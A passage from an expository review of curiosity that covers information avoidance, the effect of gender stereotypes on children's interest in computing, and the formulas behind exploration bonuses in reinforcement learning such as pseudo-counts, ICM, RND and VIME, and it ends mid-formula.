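To explain such behaviour, Golman and Loewenstein drop the assumption that beliefs matter only as a guide to action. In their theory, people also get utility directly from what they believe, and attention amplifies it. In simplified form, the contribution of one question to a person's wellbeing is

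$$w\,(v - H),$$

where $v$ is how good or bad the possible answers feel, averaged by their probabilities, $H$ is the person's uncertainty, measured as entropy, and $w$ is the attention they give the question.

Suppose a person has a 20% chance of having an incurable illness. Knowing they have it would feel like −10, and knowing they do not would feel like 0. Before a test, with an attention weight of 1, $v$ is −2 and the uncertainty is 0.72 bits, for a total of −2.72. If attention stays the same, the test removes the uncertainty and raises the total to −2 on average, so the person should want to know. But a diagnosis is hard to ignore. If a positive result doubles the person's attention, the average falls to 0.2 × 2 × (−10) = −4, and the person is better off not knowing.

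*The ostrich effect* uses a similar mechanism to explain investors' behaviour. In its model, paying attention to news increases the news's psychological impact and makes people adjust faster to a new standard for judging gains and losses. An investor who has heard that the market fell already expects a loss, but can soften its impact by not looking up the exact figure.

The example also implies that constant worriers should be more willing to find out. If the person already gave the illness a weight of 2, their total before the test would be −5.44, and a test would raise it to −4 even if a positive result kept their attention at that level. The evidence is mixed. In the studies that Offer and colleagues combined, anxious people were slightly more likely to avoid medical information (0.14), although anxiety can also make a bad result feel worse.

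The theory also covers the experiments on selfish choices, since some of people's beliefs about their own character are unpleasant. However, it can fit almost any pattern of seeking and avoiding information unless someone separately measures how bad a belief feels and how much attention it gets.

### Usefulness, feeling and frequency of thought

Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein proposed an account that is easier to measure. They argue that people estimate how useful information will be, how it will make them feel, and whether it concerns something they often think about. The value of the information is a weighted sum,

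$$V = \beta_1 I + \beta_2 F + \beta_3 C,$$

where $I$ is usefulness, $F$ is feeling, $C$ is the connection with the person's usual thoughts, and the weights vary between people. Any of the three can be negative, and if the total is negative, the person avoids the information.

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, ran five studies with 543 people. Participants rated how much they wanted to know each of 40 pieces of information, from −3 to 3. Some concerned how friends and family had rated the participant on traits such as intelligence. Others concerned finance, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound, or health, such as whether the participant carried a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Participants then rated how useful each answer would be, how they would feel knowing it and never knowing it, and how often they thought about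 the subject.

| Subject | Weight on usefulness | Weight on feeling | Weight on frequency of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own traits (first study) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Finance (first session) | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Health | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

All three ratings helped predict what people wanted to know on every topic. Usefulness mattered about twice as much for finance and health as for the participants' own traits, while the weight on feeling hardly changed. In nearly every comparison, the model with all three motives fitted better than models with only one or two.

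People also differed from each other. Usefulness was the dominant motive for 58% of participants when the information was about health, but no single motive dominated across the group when it was about their own traits. Kelly and Sharot retested some people about three weeks later and scored consistency on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone's weights kept their relative positions. For traits, the scores were 0.54 for feeling, 0.56 for frequency of thought and 0.30 for usefulness. For finance, the score for frequency of thought was only 0.02. A person's reasons for wanting information are therefore partly stable, but they depend on the topic.

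Participants stated preferences that had no consequences for them. They also did so before rating their reasons, so they may have adjusted the reasons to fit. For example, a person who had just declined to learn their result for the Alzheimer's gene could easily decide that it would have been useless.

The third motive is the one the rational theories of curiosity leave out. It can explain why someone wants to know a fact that is neither useful nor pleasant, as long as the fact concerns a subject they already think about. It does not explain how they came to think about that subject.

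### People who want the bad news

To test whether a dislike of bad news reduces curiosity, Van Lieshout and colleagues included draws from their vase of marbles that could only cost the participant money, between 10 and 90 cents. People were less curious about losses than about gains. But in both cases they were more curious about uncertain outcomes than about nearly certain ones, and the effect of uncertainty did not reliably differ between gains and losses. The pattern was the same when participants had to wait a few seconds to see the outcome.

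The researchers conclude, in line with the brain studies, that people have separate motives for reducing uncertainty and for hearing good news. This would explain how the same person can avoid one piece of bad news and seek another. Expecting bad news reduces curiosity, but someone who is uncertain enough can still want to know.

People will even accept physical pain to find out something useless. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people a series of lotteries in which a coin had a different number of points on each side. Participants could accept a few seconds of heat on the forearm to learn which colour stood for which amount, and so how much they had won. They received the winnings either way, and refusing the heat didn't save time because they had to wait just as long.

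The researchers adjusted the heat to each person. The highest level averaged 45.8 °C, which participants rated about 15 on a pain scale from 0 to 20. They accepted it in nearly half of the trials. They accepted pain more often when the average prize was larger and when the two possible prizes differed more. More anxious people were more likely to accept low pain (a correlation of about 0.35), as one would expect if not knowing bothered them more, but not higher levels of pain.

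The experiment shows that people will put up with something unpleasant to get information, but not that they will do so to get bad news. Every coin paid something, so the worst that participants could learn was that they had won the smaller prize, and the whole bonus was at most 10 Australian dollars. People also soon forget losing 90 cents, while they may think about a diagnosis of Huntington's disease for years. Laboratory studies therefore provide little evidence about whether curiosity would overcome dread when the stakes are high.

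### When not knowing is reasonable

Avoidance is easiest to defend when the information is painful and cannot improve any decision. Watson's request is close to this case, though even an incurable disease leaves some decisions open, such as when to retire or whether to have children. If the illness is treatable, the distress has to be much greater to justify avoidance. In the example at the start of this section, the free test was worth 12 points and had a 20% chance of bringing bad news. If good news brings no relief, the patient should refuse the test only if a positive result would cause more than 60 points of distress, which is also the difference between treating the illness and leaving it untreated.

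A person may also have reason to distrust their own reaction. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, imagines that Ann is about to bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias and can watch the first toss for free. If it lands heads, she should think the chance of another head is two thirds, and a bet that wins or loses $1 is worth 33 cents on average. But she might read too much into one toss and take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which costs her $2 on average. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability that she overreacts, watching the toss is worth

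$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon.$$

This is negative when $\varepsilon$ is greater than one in seven. Without the first toss, Ann would have no reason to bet and would lose nothing. Good's theorem does not apply to her because it assumes she is certain to interpret the evidence correctly.

Neth suggests that the same reasoning could apply to a blood test in which a marker has risen but is still within the normal range. A patient may see a trend in random variation and ask for unnecessary further tests. Investors may have a similar reason not to check their shares every day. Columbia Business School reports that "ostriches" trade less after market downturns, and suggests that not looking may protect them from overreacting. The login data are consistent with this, but trading less does not show that these investors earned more.

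People could use this argument to excuse almost any refusal, so it needs evidence that the person tends to overreact. For a medical test, agreeing with a doctor beforehand what each result would mean may also be a better remedy than ignorance. Other kinds of deliberate ignorance are easier to justify. A teacher who marks essays without seeing the names avoids favouring some pupils, and parents who prefer not to know their baby's sex before birth lose little by waiting.

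The case for knowing is stronger when ignorance can harm other people. Someone who avoids an HIV test may delay their own treatment and also infect a partner. The participants who declined to click the button may have spared themselves some guilt, but the other person still ended up with less money.

In *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur (2024) asked 1,200 Americans whether they would accept each of eight vaccines. Participants could uncover facts about benefits, side effects and their probabilities by moving the cursor over boxes on a screen. People opposed to COVID-19 vaccination looked at none of the evidence in 18% of their decisions, compared with 7% for people in favour. When opponents decided without looking, they almost always refused the vaccine.

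People who had already decided had little reason to look, so the study does not show that ignorance caused the refusals. Supporters who looked at nothing accepted vaccines more often than supporters who looked at some of the evidence, perhaps because they already trusted the institutions behind the vaccines. The modelling suggested that opponents gave little weight to the evidence they uncovered, so making them look might not have changed their minds.

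Researchers know much less about the consequences of avoidance than about how common it is. Offer and colleagues had planned to analyse its effects on wellbeing, life satisfaction and mortality, but found too little data.

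## How identity and belonging shape interest

Kelly and Sharot found that people want information about subjects they often think about, but this doesn't explain how they come to think about those subjects. It is partly because knowing about a subject makes people curious to learn more. They still have to start learning about it, though, and they are less likely to start if the subject seems meant for other people.

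### From a moment's curiosity to a lasting interest

In *The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development*, Hidi and Renninger (2006) divide the growth of an interest into four phases. In the first, something triggers a passing interest, as when a child sees a clever trap in a chess game. In the second, the child's surroundings maintain the interest, perhaps because a friend keeps offering to play. In the third, the child starts returning to chess without prompting and asking questions about it. By the fourth, the interest is well developed and lasts through boredom and defeat. Hidi and Renninger call the first two phases situational interest and the last two individual interest.

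Researchers have tested this sequence less than its popularity suggests. *Interest development* (2017) described the model's empirical support as limited and tested one of its assumptions on 187 primary school science pupils. It found that repeatedly arousing situational interest affected how individual interest grew. However, pupils who already leaned towards science may have been easier to interest in each lesson. Hidi and Renninger restate the model in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development: Addressing Individual Differences* (2026), arguing that any typically functioning person can develop an interest and that fluctuations along the way are normal. Their claim is about what people are capable of and does not predict which subject a person will take up.

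Knowledge helps carry an interest from one phase to the next. In *Influence of Topic Knowledge on Curiosity*, Wade and Kidd played people unfamiliar news stories and varied how many sentences came before and after a decision point. Listeners were most curious when they felt they knew a moderate amount about the topic, and they were less likely to switch away from stories they were curious about. One explanation, which Dukes (2024) attributes to the psychologist Paul Silvia, is that people find something interesting if it is new or complex and they feel able to understand it. For example, an unusual opening move is new to everyone, but people need to know the usual ones to see what is odd about it.

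An expert can stay interested in a subject even if curiosity peaks at moderate knowledge, because the peak applies to a single question or story. A chess player who has settled one question about an opening now half-understands several others, so curiosity about each question can fade while interest in chess lasts for decades.

This kind of feedback can produce large differences between people who start out the same. Suppose a pupil spends 100 free hours on either mathematics or music and decides each hour by drawing a ticket from a hat. The hat starts with one ticket for each subject, and after each draw the pupil returns the ticket and adds another for the same subject. After 100 hours, every total from 0 to 100 hours of mathematics is equally likely. Two pupils with the same marks and the same use for mathematics could therefore develop very different interests by luck alone.

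*Divergence in children's gender stereotypes and motivation across STEM fields* (Master, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that women in the United States earn 63% of bachelor's degrees in the biological sciences but only 21% of those in computer science and engineering. Luck cannot explain differences between groups this large, because it would draw as many girls as boys to each subject. The pattern needs a cause that members of a group share.

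### Hearing that girls are less interested

In *Gender stereotypes about interests start early and cause gender disparities*, Master, Meltzoff and Cheryan (2021) showed 50 eight-year-old girls two activity folders, one marked with a triangle and the other with a rectangle. A researcher told them that girls were much less interested than boys in one activity but equally interested in the other, and that girls and boys did equally well at both. The researchers assigned the descriptions to the folders at random, and the girls could not look inside.

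The girls were much less interested in the activity that other girls supposedly disliked. The average ratings differed by slightly more than one standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary ($d$ = 1.10). Only 20% chose to take that activity's folder home.

In a second experiment, 122 children aged 8 and 9 heard similar descriptions of two computer science activities. Girls again preferred the activity without the stereotype ($d$ = 0.69), and 35% took the stereotyped one home. Boys were equally interested in both. Girls and boys did not differ reliably in their interest in the activity without the stereotype, so in this experiment the stereotyped description created the gap between them.

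The children had almost no other information, and the researcher repeated the descriptions when asking which folder they wanted. Some may have guessed which answer the researcher expected, a possibility that Master and colleagues examined in further tests. In a real course, students also have a teacher, friends and some idea of the content, so a single sentence should matter less.

The stereotype mattered less in a later study of 208 eighth-graders, about 13 years old. Master, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Causes and consequences of stereotypes*, told them about two computer science courses that their high school would supposedly offer. On a scale from 1 to 6, girls' interest averaged 2.43 for the course that girls supposedly liked less and 2.71 for the other. Boys averaged 3.64 and 3.68. Removing the stereotype reduced the gap between boys and girls from 1.21 points to 0.97, about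 a fifth. When girls had to pick one of the two courses, 79% picked the one without the stereotype, but many may not have wanted either.

Pupils can infer the stereotype without being told it. In a second experiment, they inferred from the small number of girls taking a course that girls were less interested in it, and girls were less keen to enrol. In a third experiment, pupils were told that girls were interested in one of two courses with few girls, to counter this inference. This raised girls' interest only from 2.69 to 2.80. It also made girls think that boys were more interested in the course, so the gap they perceived hardly changed.

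These stereotypes vary by subject. In the 2025 surveys of 2,765 American pupils, Master and colleagues found that beliefs about who likes and is good at a subject strongly favoured boys in computer science and engineering but slightly favoured girls in mathematics. Boys were also more interested than girls in computing and engineering, while the difference in mathematics was small or absent. So an American girl who thinks mathematics is for other people may not have got the idea from a general belief that it is for boys.

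### Games for very smart children

Beliefs about ability can also make children less interested in an activity. In *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability emerge early and influence children's interests*, Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017) found that six-year-old girls were less likely than boys to think of their own sex as "really, really smart". They then introduced children aged 6 and 7 to two similar games. According to Princeton University's *Smart talk*, they presented one as being for very smart children and the other as being for hard workers. Girls were less interested than boys in the game for very smart children.

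The size of this effect is uncertain. When Bian and colleagues combined the 6- and 7-year-olds from two experiments, the difference between boys and girls was $d$ = 0.51, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.88. In the second of these experiments, the result for 6-year-olds alone was just short of statistical significance ($p$ = 0.056).

Later research in other countries provides more evidence that the stereotype exists than that it affects interest. *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability in Japanese children* (2022) found signs of the stereotype at about age 7, partly matching the American results. Zhao, Setoh and colleagues (2022), in *The acquisition of the gender-brilliance stereotype*, tested 731 Chinese Singaporeans and found the stereotype in adults and in children aged 8 to 12, more strongly in the older children. Both studies measured what children associate with brilliance, so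 neither shows whether the association makes girls avoid a game.

### What a classroom looks like

People can infer from the objects in a room who belongs there. In *Ambient belonging* (2009), Cheryan, Plaut and colleagues brought students who were not studying computer science into a small classroom. Some saw Star Trek posters, video game boxes and Coke cans, while others saw nature posters, art and a dictionary. The researchers told them to ignore the objects because another class shared the room. Women who saw the stereotypical objects then reported less interest in computer science than women who saw the other objects, whose interest matched the men's.

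The University of Washington's *Of girls and geeks* (2009) describes three further experiments in which students imagined workplaces. In one, women chose between two teams that differed only in the objects in their workrooms, and 82% chose the team without stereotypical objects. Both teams were all female, so the women could not have been avoiding male colleagues. In another, women preferred the web design company without stereotypical objects, while men preferred the one with them.

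*Computing Whether She Belongs* (Master, Cheryan and Meltzoff, 2016) extended the work to high school students, using photographs of two computer science classrooms, one stereotypical and one not. The researchers told students that the courses had the same material and homework and equal numbers of boys and girls. On a scale from 1 to 7, girls in the first experiment rated their interest in a computer science course at 2.91 before seeing either classroom, 2.80 for the stereotypical room and 3.69 for the non-stereotypical one. Boys' ratings hardly changed. The stereotypical room did not reliably lower girls' interest, which suggests that many had already pictured a room like it.

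The table compares the experiments on labels and classrooms that asked girls to choose between two options. The effect sizes are only roughly comparable, because the researchers did not calculate them all the same way.

| What differed between the options | Girls tested | Effect on girls' interest ($d$) | Girls choosing the more welcoming option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of an unknown activity | 50, aged 8 | 1.10 | 80% |
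| Description of a computing activity | 60, aged 8–9 | 0.69 | 65% |
| Objects in a classroom | 77, in high school | 0.36 | 68% |
| Description of a computing course | 84, in eighth grade | 0.45 | 79% |
| Share of girls in a course | 125, in middle school | 0.36 | 69% |
| Statement that girls like a course | 249, in middle school | 0.15 | 63% |

The results in the table agree in direction, but Master and Cheryan took part in every experiment, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable. Related work on identity has not always replicated. A well-known 1999 study reported that reminding Asian women of identities linked to stereotypes about mathematics changed their test scores. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* used an analysis fixed in advance and found no such effect. It measured performance, and its reminders were subtler than a statement that girls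 dislike a course, so the failed replication does not refute the experiments on interest.

Most of these experiments measured interest within minutes. In a related experiment, women who talked to someone fitting the stereotype of a computer scientist were less interested in majoring in computer science, both immediately afterwards and two weeks later. This was true whether the person was a man or a woman. Two weeks is still short compared with the years it takes to develop an individual interest.

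### Believing that interests can grow

Some people think that everyone has a few fixed interests and has to find them, while others think that interests develop. In *Implicit Theories of Interest* (2018), O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton report five studies of these beliefs. People who held the fixed view, including some whom the researchers had led towards it, were less interested in subjects outside their existing interests and more likely to expect endless motivation once they had found a passion.

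The last study tested what happens when a new interest becomes difficult. Participants watched an engaging video about astrophysics and then read a hard article on the same subject. Those whom the researchers had led to see interests as fixed lost more interest than the others. Yale-NUS College's *"Find your passion" may not be the best advice after all* concludes that the common advice to find a passion may be limiting. People who take difficulty as a sign that they have chosen the wrong subject will tend to give up during the slow start of an S-shaped learning curve.

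Students may become interested in more subjects if they learn that interests can be developed. O'Keefe, Dweck, Walton and Elizabeth Horberg piloted a 30-minute online module on developing interests with 175 students at a small liberal arts school. According to Progress Focused's *Growth mindset intervention increases interest in math and science* (2023), this approach can raise interest and grades among students who do not see themselves as a "math or science person".

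There is reason to wait for independent replications before relying on this. Schools have used a similar intervention much more widely, teaching pupils that intelligence can grow. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that positive results are rare and may be due to poor study design, flawed reporting and bias. Their review concerns achievement, so a module about interests could still work.

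### Avoiding the other side's arguments

Political identity affects which arguments people want to hear. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined studies in which people could choose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. People preferred supporting information, with an average effect of $d$ = 0.36. The preference was stronger for views people held with conviction or connected with their values. It reversed when the challenging information was relevant to a goal they were pursuing.

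Some people will give up a chance at more money to avoid reading opposing political views. In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) let supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage choose between reading their own side's arguments for entry into a $7 draw and reading the other side's for entry into a $10 draw. Most people on both sides chose their own side's arguments. Because a chance of winning an extra $3 is worth little, the result shows that the aversion is common but not that it is strong.

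Frimer and colleagues found that partisans expected listening to the other side to be frustrating and tiring, and thought it could damage their relationship with the speaker. Already knowing the other side's views did not account for their lack of interest in hearing them. People avoid medical results for similar reasons, but without the added risk of falling out with someone.

Curiosity may counteract the influence of group identity. In many surveys, liberals and conservatives who know more science disagree more on questions such as climate change. *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (Kahan, Landrum and colleagues, 2017) found no such widening among people with more science curiosity, which was measured partly by what they chose to read and watch. In an experiment, curious people were more willing to pick a news story that contradicted their side's view of climate change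 if its headline promised a surprise. The researchers could not assign people to be curious, so another trait, such as a weaker attachment to a party, might explain both the curiosity and the choice.

### How Wikipedia readers move between subjects

Wikipedia readers can choose from millions of articles, whereas an experiment offers only a few options. Zhou, Patankar and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership*, analysed the reading of 482,760 people in 14 languages. They mapped the articles each person read as a network and measured how closely the articles were related. "Hunters" stayed among closely related articles, and "busybodies" moved between loosely related ones. The researchers also found evidence of a third style, the "dancer", who makes creative leaps between distant subjects.

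A hunter's record looks like that of someone with a well-developed interest, while a busybody's looks like that of someone who takes a brief interest in many things. The styles were associated with differences between countries in education and inequality, so the tendency to specialise may depend partly on circumstances. But the records do not show why anyone opened an article, so a student writing an essay on volcanoes would look like a hunter even if volcanoes bored them. The records also leave out the subjects a person considered and rejected, and identity should matter most in those decisions.

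### Belonging and its rivals

A girl might stay out of a computing class because she feels she doesn't belong there, but she may also have had little contact with the subject, expect to do badly, see no use for it or prefer something else.

Less contact with computer science is not enough to explain girls' lower interest in it. The girls in the high school experiment had taken as many computer science classes as the boys (about half a class on average), yet they were less interested before they saw either room. Computer science was compulsory in the Rhode Island schools that Master, Meltzoff and Cheryan surveyed for their 2021 study, and girls were still slightly less interested in one large sample ($d$ = 0.20). Boys may have had more contact with computers at home. A small difference in early choices could also grow, since a girl who skips the first course has less knowledge to make her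 curious about the second. *Cultural stereotypes as gatekeepers* (2015) reports that men entering American colleges were more than four times as likely as women to intend to major in computer science or engineering. Most of the gap therefore arises because girls do not choose these fields before college, and much less of it because women leave them later.

Expected success and expected usefulness fit more easily into the rational analysis because they correspond to its two terms, the gain in confidence and the need for the topic. The eighth-grade girls expected to do worse in the course that girls supposedly liked less, even though the researchers had told them that girls and boys did equally well. This expectation statistically accounted for 0.08 of the 0.29-point drop in their interest. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, belonging did not reliably account for any of the drop.

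Belonging was a better explanation in the other studies. It accounted for the effect of the stereotype on girls aged 8 and 9. Among high school students, it explained why girls were less interested than boys in the stereotypical classroom, even after Master and colleagues controlled for expected success and usefulness. However, girls' ratings of belonging and interest in that room correlated at 0.84, so the questions may have measured nearly the same thing. A girl who wants to take a course will probably also say that she would fit in. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to change belonging while holding the other expectations fixed.

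Stable preferences cannot explain the effects in the table, because the same girls judged both options and the researchers varied what the girls heard or saw. Such preferences may explain some of the gap that remained among eighth-graders without the stereotype, though these girls had also had years to pick up ideas about computing. Personality does predict interests to some extent. In *Predicting interest in and attitudes toward science from personality*, Feist found that openness to experience, conscientiousness, introversion and enjoyment of thinking each predicted interest in science among 655 undergraduates, but the effects tended to be small.

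Much of the influence of identity can be explained as a guess about learning or need. If a girl knows only that other girls dislike one of two folders, she has some evidence about which one she will enjoy, just as a filmgoer can learn from people with similar tastes. If she expects computer scientists to make her unwelcome, she has less reason to think she will use the skill. A partisan who thinks the other side's sources are unreliable will expect to learn little from them. These guesses may be wrong, but they are the kind of estimate that the rational analysis requires.

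The main problem with stereotypes about who likes a subject is that they prevent the experiences that could correct them. A girl who avoids a course because she expects not to like it never finds out whether she would have, and her absence makes the next girl more likely to avoid it too. An artificial agent that chose what to explore by copying similar agents would save time, but it could repeat their mistakes unless it also tried some unpopular options itself.

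Some choices are harder to explain by expected learning or usefulness. The women who chose between two all-female teams had no information that one offered more to learn or more useful skills, yet 82% made the same choice. Frimer and colleagues' participants gave up a chance of more money partly to avoid frustration. People seem to care directly about whose company they keep and what kind of person a subject would make them. To measure this preference separately, an experimenter could tell girls how much previous girls with similar marks had learned in each of two courses and how often they had used it since. These figures would be the same for both courses, and only the posters on the wall would differ.

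## How novelty, surprise and information bonuses are computed

What an artificial agent explores depends on the formula for its exploration bonus and any reward from the task, without the friends or self-image that help steer human curiosity. The ideal formulas are easy to apply to a coin but much harder to apply to a video game, where the agent receives a screen of pixels and may never see exactly the same screen twice. Engineers therefore use approximations that a computer can calculate at every step, but these sometimes reward different things from the ideal formulas.

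### What a fair coin pays

Suppose a learner flips a fair coin without knowing that it is fair, and at first considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The surprise of an outcome, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave that outcome. Whenever heads and tails have come up equally often, the learner gives each a probability of one half, so the next flip carries $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ nats of surprise, no matter how many flips came before.

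Information gain compares the learner's belief about the bias $\theta$ before and after the flip, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \int p_{\text{new}}(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

The old belief has a density of 1 everywhere. After one head, the density is $2\theta$, because biases towards heads have become more likely. The information gain is therefore $\int_0^1 2\theta\ln(2\theta)\,d\theta = \ln 2 - \tfrac12 = 0.193$ nats. A tail gives the same gain.

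Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, use the identity that expected information gain equals the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part due to noise. Before the first flip, the total is 0.693 nats. If the learner knew the coin's bias, an average of 0.5 nats would remain, because some coins are predictable and others are not. The expected gain is the difference, 0.193 nats. As the learner becomes surer that the coin is fair, the noise term rises towards 0.693 and the gain shrinks to about $1/(2n)$ after $n$ flips.

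A count bonus equals $1/\sqrt{N}$ the $N$th time an outcome appears, regardless of the agent's beliefs. The table shows the bonus for the next flip when half of the flips so far were heads. The last column shows the average count bonus for a screen that picks one of 5,000 pictures at random.

| Flips or pictures so far | Surprise, coin | Information gain, coin | Count bonus, coin | Count bonus, screen |
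|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.040 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Over 1,000 coin flips, surprise adds up to 693 nats and information gain to about 3 nats. The count bonus also fades for the coin, but on the screen a picture must appear about 50 times before its bonus drops to 0.14, which takes about 250,000 picture displays in total.

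### Counting visits when no image repeats

Count bonuses have the firmest theoretical basis. In a small environment, an agent's uncertainty about a state shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to that state, and a bonus of that form limits how much reward the agent can lose by exploring badly. But the agent needs a table of visit counts. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) considers a simulated walker whose state and actions comprise 26 numbers. Even with only ten bins for each number, the table would have $10^{26}$ entries, nearly all of them empty.

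Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the table with a density model, a program that learns how probable each image is from the images it has received. The agent derives a "pseudo-count" for an image $x$ in three steps. It asks the model for the probability $\rho$ of $x$, trains the model on $x$ once, and asks for the new probability $\rho'$. If the model behaved like a table with $\hat N$ visits to $x$ out of $\hat n$ in total, $\rho$ would be $\hat N/\hat n$ and $\rho'$ would be $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$. Solving these two equations gives

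$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If the probability rises from 3.03% to 4%, for example, the pseudo-count is 3. The bonus in the experiments was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N+0.01}$, which gives 0.029 for this image, 0.025 for an image with a pseudo-count of 4, and 0.5 for a completely new one. Because similar images raise each other's probabilities, an image can have a high pseudo-count even if the agent has never seen that exact image.

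The method depends on how the density model learns. Training on an image must not make that image less probable, or its pseudo-count becomes negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. If the model instead always moved its estimates 1% of the way towards the latest image, the pseudo-count of an image that made up half of all frames would stay at about 50, however often it appeared.

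Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the other side was almost zero the first time and grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, but stayed well below the true number. The pseudo-counts were therefore good enough to rank events by rarity. The test did not show which images a model should treat as similar, a choice that determines what counts as novel for the agent.

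### Prediction error in learned features

Predicting every pixel is a poor basis for a surprise bonus, because the exact position of each leaf on a windy day is unpredictable and makes no difference to the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore measured the error on a compressed description of the scene. Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) has three parts, all of them neural networks:

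- An encoder turns four small greyscale frames into a list of 288 numbers, called features and written $\phi(s)$.
- An inverse model receives the features from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this task pushes the encoder to keep whatever reveals the effects of actions.
- A forward model receives the earlier features and the action, and predicts the later features.

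After each action, the agent compares the forward model's prediction $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ with the actual features and receives

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. With only two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.9) and an outcome of (0.5, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the bonus is 0.125 times $\eta$. All three networks then train on the transition, so the same event usually pays less next time. With this bonus and no points from the game, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

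Training does not push the encoder to represent leaves, since they do not help the inverse model predict the agent's action. But Pathak and colleagues also wanted the features to cover things that the agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. The car does not help predict the agent's action either, so the encoder may ignore it along with the leaves.

### A prediction task with no noise in it

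Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced, keeps the prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict. A target network with random weights, which never change, converts each screen $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. The numbers have no meaning. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's experience to reproduce them, and the bonus is its error:

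$$r^i(x) = \lVert\hat f(x)-f(x)\rVert^2.$$

At each step, the agent passes the new screen through both networks, receives the prediction error as a bonus and later trains the predictor on that screen. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, and the predictor is capable of matching it. This removes two of the sources of prediction error that Burda and colleagues had listed, randomness and a model that is too weak. The remaining error comes mostly from a lack of training on similar screens, so RND measures novelty even though it is computed as a prediction error. The predictor soon learns to match the target's output for pictures of heads and tails, and the coin then stops producing a bonus. A television with endless new pictures continues to produce one, as it does under a count-based bonus.

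Burda and colleagues tested prediction error as a measure of novelty on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many images of zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured the error on new images of the second digit. The error was lower when the predictor had trained on more images of that digit, as it should be for a measure of novelty.

However, the method relies on the predictor learning imperfectly. A predictor that copied the target exactly would have no error on any screen, even ones the agent had never visited. Standard training did not find such a predictor in the digit test, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists a milder version of the problem as one of RND's two drawbacks. The bonus disappears over time as the predictor generalises. The other drawback is sensitivity to the target's random starting weights. The frozen target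 network also cannot adjust to the scale of its inputs, so Burda and colleagues standardised each pixel first. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistency in the bonus by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which lets its designers calculate how the bonus will shrink.

### Information gain and disagreement

To calculate information gain, an agent needs a probability distribution over all the ways the world might work. For a coin, this is a distribution over one number, the probability of heads. For a neural network that predicts the next state, it is a distribution over all the network's weights, and updating it exactly after an observation is usually infeasible.

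Houthooft and colleagues approximated it by giving each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation. Their method, also called VIME, works as follows:

1. The agent acts, observes the next state and stores the transition.
2. It calculates how the bell curves would change if the model learned from this one transition.
3. It adds up the divergence between the old and new curves over all the weights.
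4. It divides the sum by the median of earlier sums, multiplies it by a constant and adds it to the task reward.
5. At regular intervals, it trains the model on stored transitions and the policy on the combined rewards.

If an observation shifts the curve for one weight from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, that weight contributes 0.168 nats to the sum. Treating the weights separately makes the sum easy to calculate but ignores any links between them. The division in step 4 also departs from the ideal, because the bonus may not fade when it should. If an agent only flipped a coin, each gain would be about as large as the recent median, so the bonus would stay roughly constant.

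VIME explored much better than random actions in several simulated control tasks with rare rewards. But *VASE* (2019) points out that VIME trains slowly, because each reward requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Plain surprise was faster to compute but performed less well.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used a cheaper substitute for a full distribution, a group of five forward models. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random resample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

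$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert f_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar f(s_t,a_t)\rVert^2,$$

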